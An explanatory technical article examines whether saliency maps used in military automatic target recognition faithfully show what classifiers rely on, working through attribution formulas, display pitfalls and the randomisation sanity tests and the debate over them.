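# Faithfulness failures of saliency maps and the verification of military targets

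## Target recognition, saliency maps and the question of faithfulness

A saliency map is a coloured overlay on an image, meant to show which parts of the image led a classifier to its answer. A classifier is a trained model that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes. Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in image-recognition software, and since the 2010s defence agencies and contractors have proposed showing them to the people who must confirm or reject a target. How much those people can learn from a map depends on its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the classifier's output depends on.

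Suppose a drone photographs a road, and software finds a vehicle and labels it a missile launcher. The operator's screen shows the label, a score of 91% and a patch of red and yellow over the vehicle. The operator, who has to confirm or reject the label, may well take the patch as a sign that the software has actually recognised a launcher. Whether the operator is right to do so depends on how the system turns the sensor's data into what appears on the screen.

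### From the sensor to the screen

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects and classifies objects of military interest in sensor data. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical design to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. A fast first pass over the whole scene discards ground that clearly holds no target. A slower second pass examines the remaining patches and rejects natural features that resemble targets. The two passes together are now considered detection. Classification then assigns a type to each remaining candidate.

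The classifier is now usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that turns the pixels of a small cut-out around the vehicle into one number for each class, called the class score. The arithmetic includes many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a program sets during training. The program runs labelled example images through the network, compares the scores with the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the scores more accurate. After many repetitions, the weights hold what the network has learned. Developers don't write rules such as "launchers carry a long tube" into the network, and they can't simply read such rules off the weights after training.

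Most classifiers convert the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which can be shown as percentages. Only classes in the training set receive a share, so for an unfamiliar type of vehicle the full 100% is still divided among the wrong classes. Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAHD*, used US Army funding to build a radar-image classifier that shows the highest percentages to a commanding officer, who makes the final decision. It correctly classified 99.2% of images in MSTAR, a standard public collection of radar images of military vehicles. For one image of a 2S1, a self-propelled howitzer, it gave 52.6% to the correct class and 33.5% to an anti-aircraft gun. For an image of a BTR-70 personnel carrier, it ranked a different vehicle, the BMP-2, first with 46.4% and the BTR-70 second with 39.2%.

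The saliency overlay is produced after the classifier has labelled the image, and it does not affect the label. An attribution method takes the trained classifier and a single image, and gives each part of the image a number for its importance to a chosen class score. The display colours the high numbers red. *xAI-CV* (2025) describes most of these methods as post-hoc, meaning that they analyse a network after its training is over, using either its internal signals or the way its output changes when someone alters the input.

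The operator's role varies. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, a paper by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues from the American contractor Raytheon, describes a typical arrangement. Sensors in space, in the air and on the ground produce more data than people can look through, so algorithms flag potential targets. These algorithms may come from several vendors and vary in reliability. Analysts then judge whether the flagged material supports or contradicts their hypotheses, and nominate targets.

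### Radar images and the appeal of an overlay

ATR works on visible-light images, infrared images (which record heat), and synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images. A SAR sensor on a moving aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses and combines the echoes it gathers along the flight path into an image of the ground. Armed forces value SAR because it needs no sunlight and its wavelengths pass through cloud.

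Radar images are hard to read. The echoes interfere with one another and produce a salt-and-pepper grain called speckle. According to *Hardware-Aware Deployment of Joint SAR Compression and Despeckling on FPGA* (2026), speckle can carry information about surfaces but makes the image less legible. Geometry also distorts the image. The radar looks sideways and sorts echoes by distance, so the raised, near side of an object appears displaced towards the sensor (layover), and the ground behind the object appears dark because no pulse reaches it. *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026) points out both effects around the industrial structures of a port, where an unwary reader could mistake a radar shadow for water or asphalt.

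Even the bright spots on a vehicle may not be parts that anyone would name. In one radar image of an army truck in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997), a strong return comes from a corner of the cargo bed, where two walls and the floor meet and reflect the pulse straight back. Zhou and colleagues note that different parts may dominate the echo if the vehicle turns a little. *SARLO-80* (2026) reports that some objects that are easy to describe in an optical picture are much harder to recognise in radar, and *SARLANG-1M* (2025) notes that even labelling radar images for training takes expert knowledge.

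An operator can look at a photograph of a vehicle and see roughly whether the label fits. A radar image shows a grey smear and a few bright dots, so that check is weak or missing, and an overlay at least shows the operator where to look. But the overlay is also harder to check on a radar image. An operator can tell whether a highlighted patch on a photograph lies on the launch tube or the cab, but without radar training cannot say what part of the vehicle, if any, produced a highlighted bright dot.

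### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a person. It is easy to confuse with faithfulness because a person looking at a saliency map can judge only its plausibility.

Imagine two launcher classifiers. One has learned the shape of the launch tube, and its score collapses if someone edits the tube out of the picture. The other learned from pictures in which launchers always stood in freshly cleared ground, and its score depends on the bare earth around the vehicle. A saliency map that highlights the tube looks plausible for either classifier, but it is faithful only for the tube classifier. For the bare-earth classifier, it hides the fault. A map that highlights the bare earth looks like a malfunction, and it would be one if it came from the tube classifier. If it came from the bare-earth classifier, it would be faithful and would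 help the operator find the fault. But the operator sees only the map, and can't tell from a highlighted tube which classifier produced it.

Wijeratne and colleagues may have produced something like the faithful map that looks wrong. When their classifier was right, the red pixels fell mostly on the vehicle and its radar shadow. On the BTR-70 that it mistook for a BMP-2, the red pixels were scattered over the background (everything except the vehicle and its shadow). They conclude that background noise caused the error, and advise officers not to rely on the classifier alone in such cases. That advice would be useful if the score depended on the red pixels, but they did not test whether it did. They also do not report how often red pixels appeared in the background when the label was correct. An officer who does not yet know whether a label is correct would need that information.

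Researchers, too, often judge maps by how they look. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compares six attribution methods on a single trained network. It credits the new method with landing accurately on the target and faults an older one, Grad-CAM, for sometimes highlighting background. But such a comparison cannot show whether the network used the background in those images. If it did, Grad-CAM was the more faithful method and the tidier maps were misleading.

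### Four questions a patch might seem to answer

An operator who sees a warm patch on a vehicle could take it as an answer to any of these:

1. Where is the object? Detection has already settled this, and a box around the vehicle would show it as well. Since the classifier receives a cut-out with the candidate near the middle, a map that lit up the centre of every cut-out would land on the vehicle nearly every time, and would reveal nothing about the classifier.
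2. What did the classifier rely on? Attribution methods compute their maps to address this question and no other. Whether a given map answers it correctly is the question of faithfulness.
3. Is the label correct? That depends on what is standing on the road. A classifier can rely on the tube-like shape and be wrong because the shape is the boom of a crane lorry. It can rely on bare earth and happen to be right.
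4. May the object be attacked? A correctly labelled launcher may belong to the operator's own side. The military standard here is positive identification, reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a lawful military target, and it takes in facts that no pixel of the image contains.

One can reasonably argue that a label is more likely to be correct when the classifier relies on the right features, because such a classifier should be right more often. But this is a claim about how often the classifier is right, and it needs evidence for the particular classifier and kind of map.

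### How overlays came to be proposed for military use

Well before neural networks took over, target recognition systems could show analysts more than a label. In the 1990s DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, was developing SAIP, a system to reduce the work of reading radar images. Novak and colleagues wrote that a target report typically took seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty minutes, and that with SAIP two analysts and a supervisor could produce one within five. SAIP's classifier compared each candidate with stored templates, each an average radar image of one vehicle type from one angle, and converted the smallest pixel-by-pixel difference for each type into a confidence value. The analyst saw the candidate, the confidence values and the best-matching templates. This display was faithful almost by construction, because it showed the comparison that had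 produced the confidence values. A neural network stores no such templates, so any comparable explanation of its output has to come from a further calculation, which may not reflect how the network produced that output.

DARPA took up the problem again with its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme, which it formulated in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site that hosts the programme's software. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), starts with an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from algorithms and must weed out frequent false alarms. According to the call, good explanations would help the analyst do this better. In a briefing to bidders the next day, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), listed questions that users of opaque systems have, including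 "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?". He gave the example of a system that identifies "two trucks performing a loading activity" and explains its choice to an analyst, who then decides whether to report it.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) describes eleven development teams, whose many kinds of explanation included overlays, written sentences, causal models and well-chosen training examples. Raytheon BBN used Grad-CAM and a Texas A&M team used heat maps. In his slides *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) writes that the Raytheon visualisations "directly highlight portions of the raw data that support a choice".

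Gunning gave the best argument for such highlights in *AI, Please Explain Yourself*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. A classifier told wolves from huskies, and highlighting showed that it was responding to snow, which appeared in all the wolf pictures and none of the husky pictures. He argued that a user who saw this would know where the system might go wrong. The argument is sound if the highlight is faithful and the user can tell that the highlighted feature is irrelevant. Anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf, but it is much harder to see that a bright dot is not part of a launcher.

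DARPA planned to measure whether explanations worked. Gunning and Aha list the criteria: the quality of the explanation against set standards, the user's satisfaction, the user's understanding of the system, performance on the task, and appropriate trust. None of these directly measures whether an explanation matches the model it describes. The closest is the test of understanding, which includes whether users can predict what the system will do in new situations. An unfaithful explanation ought to make those predictions worse, so the test measures faithfulness only indirectly.

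Later proposals more openly treat evidence of what a classifier relied on as evidence that its label is correct. Stramandinoli and colleagues write that ATR operators need explanations of individual results to "verify that the identified target is, in fact, the correct one". When the classifier can't be inspected, they suggest training a second network on its inputs and outputs and drawing the saliency map from that network. Their prototype counted the engines of aircraft in satellite images. Some of its maps highlighted wings, tails and engines, and they call these maps promising. Others highlighted the edge of the image. But even the promising maps describe the second network, which can give the same answers as the original classifier for different reasons.

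In *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026) present Digital Shield, a system that detects twelve classes of military asset in Saudi aerial imagery at 35 frames per second. It produces a visual explanation only for high-risk detections, where a wrong label would matter most, or when the operator asks for one. They write that this "supports operator verification". They report a score of 92.3% on a standard measure of detection accuracy, but that score does not measure whether the explanations are faithful or how often an operator who relied on one would catch a wrong label.

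## How saliency maps are computed

Different attribution methods measure different things, so two saliency maps in the same red and yellow may show quite different quantities.

In the formulas below, $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for image $x$, and $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$. Most methods use the raw score, before the network converts it to a percentage. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman noted in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) that the percentage for one class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

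### Gradients

The simplest map, which Simonyan and colleagues introduced for deep image classifiers, shows the gradient: the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes slightly. The software runs the image through the network to get the score, then works backwards layer by layer. Training uses the same backward pass to adjust the weights. Here the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels:

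$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

For a colour image, the map takes the largest of the values for the three colour channels at each pixel. If $M_i$ is 0.2, a tiny change to the pixel changes the score by 0.2 times that amount.

The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes to the score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a one-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though the input has raised the output from 0 to 1. A launcher classifier could behave the same way. Once the launch tube has raised the score to a plateau, brightening the tube slightly doesn't change the score, so the map leaves the tube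 dark.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by its signed gradient, giving $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. For a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, this product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score. For a neural network it is a rough estimate. A pixel with value zero always gets zero on the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, give the example of a black ball on a white background, which such a map can never highlight. In a radar image, pixel values in a vehicle's shadow are close to zero, so unless the software rescales the pixels first, the map will show little inside the shadow even if the classifier depends heavily on it.

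Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the plateau. The user first chooses a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of a feature, often a black image. The software then creates a series of images that fade from the baseline $x'$ to the real image, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each average by the pixel's total change:

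$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which is the full rise in the output. In general, the attributions add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Each pixel's attribution is therefore its share of the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of that difference.

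The shares depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the function $f = x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit with a baseline of (0, 0), but the second gets all of it with a baseline of (1, 0), because the first never changes. Both calculations are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, and they use a black image for photographs. That advice is harder to follow for radar. A black shadow gets no credit with a black baseline, because it doesn't change, but it can get a lot with a uniform grey one.

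Plain gradient maps also tend to look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues altered a photograph by amounts too small for a person to see. The label stayed correct throughout, but the gradient at a single pixel swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image, computes a map, repeats this $n$ times and averages the maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

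The result is an average sensitivity over images close to the original. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They chose these settings by eye and judged the maps partly by whether the highlights stayed on the object rather than the background, which tests plausibility.

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass itself. Many networks contain units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary gradient travels back through a ReLU only if the unit's input $z$ was positive when the network processed the image. Guided backpropagation adds a second condition, that the returning signal $R$ must also be positive:

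$$R_{\text{below}} = \begin{cases} R_{\text{above}} & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } R_{\text{above}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose two active units send signals of 2 and −3 back to the same pixel through connections of weight 1. The true gradient at that pixel is −1, but guided backpropagation discards the −3 and gives 2. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) that the method cannot identify features that lower the score, because it discards negative signals at every ReLU layer. Its output is neither a rate of change nor a share of the score. The maps are crisp, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that they hardly change when random numbers replace the network's weights.

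### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity to share out. It assigns the whole score to the output unit, then divides each unit's amount among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to unit $j$, the basic rule is:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

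If a unit has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 back to the second. Apart from small corrections, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so each pixel's value is its share of the class score under the chosen rule.

LRP has several rules. One adds a small constant to the denominator, because when the positive and negative contributions to a unit nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become enormous. Another gives extra weight to positive contributions. Developers often use different rules in different layers, so the name "LRP" alone does not specify the calculation. Sarpong and Commey note that the small-constant rule gives the same map as gradient times input when it is applied throughout a ReLU network without bias terms (fixed numbers added at each unit). In that case it has the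 same blind spot for black pixels.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Raytheon BBN used in DARPA's explanation programme, works on a layer inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid called a feature map, with high numbers where the filter's pattern is present. In Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues' *Grad-CAM* (2016), the method takes the feature maps $A^k$ from the last convolutional layer and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell. It averages those gradients over each map's $Z$ cells to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

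$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

For example, suppose a layer has only two feature maps, each with a weight for the class "launcher". Map A has a 4 in the corner where the vehicle stands and zeros elsewhere, and its weight is 0.5. Map B has a 3 in a corner of the background and zeros elsewhere. Its weight is −0.5, so more of that pattern lowers the launcher score.

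| Place | From map A | From map B | Total | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle corner | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Background corner | 0 | −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

The operator sees a clean highlight on the vehicle and an empty background. The map no longer shows the evidence against the label, which was three-quarters as large as the evidence for it.

Selvaraju and colleagues included the final step because they wanted to show the features that support the class and expected negative cells to belong to other objects. They also found that maps without the step were worse at locating the right object. The step is sensible for finding an object, but an operator who has to confirm or reject a label also needs the evidence against it. Reversing the sign of the gradients, a method described in the same paper, produces a map of that evidence. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and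 0.5, and the second map shows 1.5 on the background and nothing on the vehicle.

Averaging the gradients can also make Grad-CAM highlight places that the network did not use, as Draelos and Carin (2020) show in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Suppose the grid has four cells, and the gradients for map A are 0 in the vehicle corner, 1 in two other cells and 0 in the last. The average is still 0.5, so Grad-CAM still shows 2 on the vehicle, although a small change in that cell would not affect the score. Their alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient before adding up the maps, which gives 4 × 0 = 0 on the vehicle. They prove that for networks with a single fully connected layer after the last convolutional layer, HiResCAM highlights only places that raise the score. In networks that average each feature map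 before that final layer, all the gradients within a map are equal, so the two methods agree.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last layer's grid was 14 cells wide. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a 16-by-16-pixel square, so a vehicle 48 pixels long covers three cells. Such a map can't separate a launch tube from the cab beside it. Guided Grad-CAM adds fine detail by multiplying the map by a guided backpropagation map, but that detail comes from guided backpropagation.

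### Altering the image and watching the score

Perturbation methods hide parts of the image, run the classifier again and compare the scores. They don't need access to the network's weights, so they can be used when a vendor supplies a closed system, but one map may take hundreds or thousands of runs.

Occlusion is the most direct. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The value for a patch $p$ is the drop in the score when the square covers it:

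$$\phi_p = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with } p \text{ covered})$$

In one photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork, but covering the wheel lowered the probability most. The strongest response inside the network therefore did not show which part of the image the output depended on most.

Occlusion hides one patch at a time, so it can misstate the importance of parts that affect the score jointly. For example, a model might give a launcher score of 9 when the tube and cab are both visible, 4 with only the tube, 1 with only the cab, and 0 with neither. Covering the tube lowers the score by 8 and covering the cab lowers it by 5, so the drops add up to 13, more than the original score of 9. If either part alone were enough for a score of 9, covering one at a time would not change the score, and the map would be blank.

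SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. It reveals the regions in every possible order, and averages how much each one adds when it appears. In the first example the tube adds 4 if it comes first and 8 if it comes second, so it gets 6. The cab adds 1 or 5 and gets 3, and the two shares add up to 9. For $d$ regions, with $v(T)$ the score when only the set $T$ is visible:

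$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

An exact calculation for $d$ regions needs $2^d$ scores, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible above about 20 regions. The software therefore scores a sample of the combinations and estimates the rest.

LIME also hides random combinations of regions, but it then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the resulting scores:

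$$\min_{g}\ \sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(S_c(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if region $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden, $x_z$ is the altered image, $\pi$ gives more weight to images close to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. The coefficient $\phi_i$ estimates how much the region's presence adds to the score near the original image. The linear model is separate from the classifier, like the stand-in network that Raytheon's researchers suggested for closed systems, so its coefficients are informative only where it fits the classifier well.

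RISE skips the linear model. It applies $N$ random masks $m$, in which each pixel stays visible with probability $p$, and averages the scores of the images that show a given pixel:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} S_c(x \odot m^{(n)})\, m_i^{(n)}$$

The number is roughly the average score when pixel $i$ is visible. A pixel with no influence therefore gets the average score of all the masked images, which may be well above zero, so only the differences between pixels are informative.

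All these methods must replace the hidden region with something, and that filling acts as a baseline. A photograph with a grey square in it is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may drop for that reason alone. Radar images add a complication because a black patch closely resembles a radar shadow.

### Object detectors and vision transformers

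An object detector takes a scene and outputs a list of boxes, each with class scores and four numbers for its edges. A saliency map explains one number, so the user has to choose a detection and then one of its outputs. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) applied guided backpropagation and integrated gradients to three detectors, with separate maps for the class score and for box coordinates such as the left edge. A map for the left edge relates to the object's position and gives no reason for calling it a launcher. But in the paper's example of a person, the class map and the left-edge map both highlighted the hands, eyes and face. A viewer could not have told from the picture which output each map explained, so a display needs to label the output.

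The detector's design can also change how a method works. One of the three detectors, EfficientDet-D0, contains no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation had nothing to discard and produced ordinary gradients. With perturbation methods, hiding part of a scene may shift or remove a box, so the software needs a rule for matching the new boxes to the old one before it can compare scores.

Vision transformers divide an image into square patches and represent each one by a list of numbers. In every layer, the network updates each list by mixing in information from the others, in proportions called attention weights. An extra list, the classification token, collects information from the patches and typically feeds the final class scores. Attention rollout estimates how much of each patch reaches that token. If $A^{(\ell)}$ is the table of attention weights in layer $\ell$, and $I$ is a table in which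 each list keeps only its own information, the rollout multiplies the layers together:

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(\ell)} + I}{2}$$

The rollout map is the classification token's row in $\tilde{A}$, arranged as a grid. Each value estimates the patch's share of the information that reaches the token, assuming that attention alone determines the flow. Because the formula contains no class score, the map for a picture of a launcher next to a lorry is the same whether the operator asks about "launcher" or "lorry". It therefore cannot explain why the model chose one label over the other.

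Gradient-weighted attention methods make attention maps specific to a class. As Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen describe in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), these methods weight the maps by the gradient of the chosen class score, in one layer or across several. A patch gets a high value if attention to it is strong and more attention would raise that score. Versions that keep only positive values discard evidence against the class, as Grad-CAM does. Grad-CAM also works on transformers if the software treats the patches as cells of a feature map.

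### From numbers to colours

The method's output is a grid of numbers, and the display software makes further choices before an operator sees it.

Taking absolute values gives evidence for and against a class the same colour. Smilkov and colleagues found that this made clearer maps for ordinary photographs, where the sign of a gradient may only reflect whether an object is darker or lighter than its background. In integrated gradients, the sign shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the score relative to the baseline, so taking absolute values removes information an operator would want. A two-colour scale, such as red for positive and blue for negative, keeps that information.

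Grad-CAM software enlarges its coarse grid to the size of the image by blending neighbouring cells. The smooth contours this produces make the map look more precise than a grid 14 cells across can be.

Thresholding hides everything below a cut-off. Suppose 50 vehicle pixels each have a value of 1, and 1,000 background pixels each have 0.1. The background holds two-thirds of the total attribution. A cut-off at 15% of the maximum, which Selvaraju and colleagues used to draw boxes from their maps, removes the entire background and leaves a compact patch on the vehicle. Colour scales can also mislead. On a rainbow scale, a small difference in value near the boundary between yellow and red may look like a sharp edge.

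Most displays also normalise each map by dividing it by its own maximum, so the strongest point is always full red, even if the map has almost no positive evidence. In the Grad-CAM example, the vehicle's value of 2 becomes 1. If feature map A had held 0.04 instead of 4, the raw value would have been 0.02, which would also have become 1. The two overlays would be identical, although the evidence in one is a hundred times weaker.

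Another common version rescales each map so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum becomes 1. If the Grad-CAM totals had kept their signs, they would have run from −1.5 to 2, and a cell with no influence would be rescaled to 0.43, near the middle of the colour scale. The strongest evidence against the label would get the coldest colour, which most viewers read as unimportant.

Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that normalising hides the link between integrated gradients and the size of the score, but argue that this does not affect how people perceive the pictures. Normalising is still a problem for an operator, because it makes strong and weak evidence look alike. Padmanabhan and colleagues print the minimum and maximum next to each map, which lets a reader recover the scale. A fixed colour scale for all images would show differences in strength at a glance, though many weak maps would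 then appear almost blank.

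## Randomisation tests of saliency methods

A formula shows what an attribution method calculates, but not how much of the resulting map comes from the classifier and how much comes straight from the image. One way to find out is to replace the classifier's learned weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the new map still highlights a launcher's launch tube, the highlight is poor evidence that the original network had learned to recognise launch tubes.

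Adebayo and colleagues turned this idea into two randomisation tests in 2018. One scrambles the classifier's weights and the other scrambles its training labels.

### Scrambling the weights

The weight test starts with a trained network and its map for one image and one class. In the cascading version, the software replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and redraws the map for the same class. It then repeats this for each layer below in turn, keeping the earlier layers in the sequence randomised, until no learned weights remain. In the layer-by-layer version, it randomises one layer and leaves the others unchanged, to find out which layers the map depends on.

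Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs, and scrambled the network in 17 stages. They also tested small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). These small networks classified images well before they were scrambled, and the convolutional one labelled 99.2% of new MNIST digits correctly.

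They compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures. One of these, Spearman rank correlation, ranks the pixels of each map by value and compares the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings match, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The result can change greatly if the software drops the minus signs first. For example, one map might have four pixels with the values 0.9, −0.8, 0.1 and 0, and another might have −0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. Their correlation is −0.8 with the signs but 1 without them, because the maps are then identical.

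Another measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows at the same place in maps $A$ and $B$ and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2c + k_2}{v_A + v_B + k_2}\cdot\frac{2m_A m_B + k_1}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + k_1}$$

Here $m$ is the mean value in a window and $v$ is the variance. The covariance $c$ is high when both maps are bright in the same places, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. Identical windows score 1 and unrelated ones usually score close to 0. To check the scale, Adebayo and colleagues compared real gradient maps with pure noise, and all their measures were within 0.002 of zero.

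Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as more of the network was scrambled. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change on any of the networks, however much of the network was random. Guided backpropagation also gave virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained on children's bone X-rays and a completely random copy of it.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave intermediate results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the original and new maps stayed high. The correlation between signed values dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, even though the maps still looked alike.

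Grad-CAM's pass was not entirely clear-cut, because its maps stayed about as similar to the originals on SSIM as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier or training data. Its output for three photographs looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. The closest matches by SSIM were the maps from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that had also responded least to scrambling. An edge drawing tends to look plausible because the parts of an image that people consider important usually have edges. In a photograph of a launcher on a plain road, an edge detector would outline the launch tube whatever label the classifier had chosen.

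### Scrambling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a seven might carry the label "two". They trained a new network on the shuffled set until its answers matched the shuffled labels for more than 95% of the training images. A network can do this only by memorising individual examples, and this one did no better than guessing on new images. They then drew saliency maps for the same test images from this network and from one trained on the true labels.

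Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's highlights broke into disconnected pieces. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still gave positive importance to most of the digit. In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input, many values changed sign but the digit's shape remained, and Adebayo and colleagues warned that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed both checks.

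### Signs and black pixels

The first objection came before the full paper. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had reported in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, that random and trained networks produced similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent integrated gradients, defended the method in a reply, *A Note about*, which traced its failure on MNIST to two choices in the analysis.

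One was the dropping of minus signs. With the signs kept, the correlation fell all the way to 0.0. The other choice concerned black pixels. With a black baseline these get exactly zero whatever the network, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Two maps that share that many zeros have a high rank correlation even if nothing else about them agrees. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining values are unrelated positive numbers, the correlation works out at roughly

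$$\rho = \frac{z}{z + (1-z)^2/3}$$

which is 0.86 when half the pixels are black and 0.98 when 80% are.

Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the comparison on the non-black pixels alone, still ignoring signs. The correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was randomised, but it levelled off at about 0.4. It couldn't go much lower, because the method multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's brightness, which is the same in both maps. Random numbers multiplied by the same brightnesses gave a correlation of 0.42.

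So the numbers behind an integrated gradients map do depend on the classifier, and the full paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the signed results too. The remaining dispute is about how the map is displayed. When Sundararajan and Taly showed positive and negative values separately, parts of a handwritten eight visibly changed sign as the scrambling proceeded. The total of all the values also shrank towards zero, though normalising each map hides that. They agreed that people look at the pictures and not the numbers, and that careless display can lose the information. An operator with a normalised, all-red overlay sees the version that hardly changes, so the method still fails the test when displayed that way.

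### One object in the middle

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network has nothing else to respond to, and a map that highlights the digit may be correct for both the random and the trained network. The test would then count the similarity between two correct maps against the method. ImageNet has the same problem to a lesser degree, since many of its photographs show one object near the centre.

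They therefore made up tasks in which a trained network ought to look somewhere different:

- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell which images were incomplete. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and the random network.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the object that each network needed.
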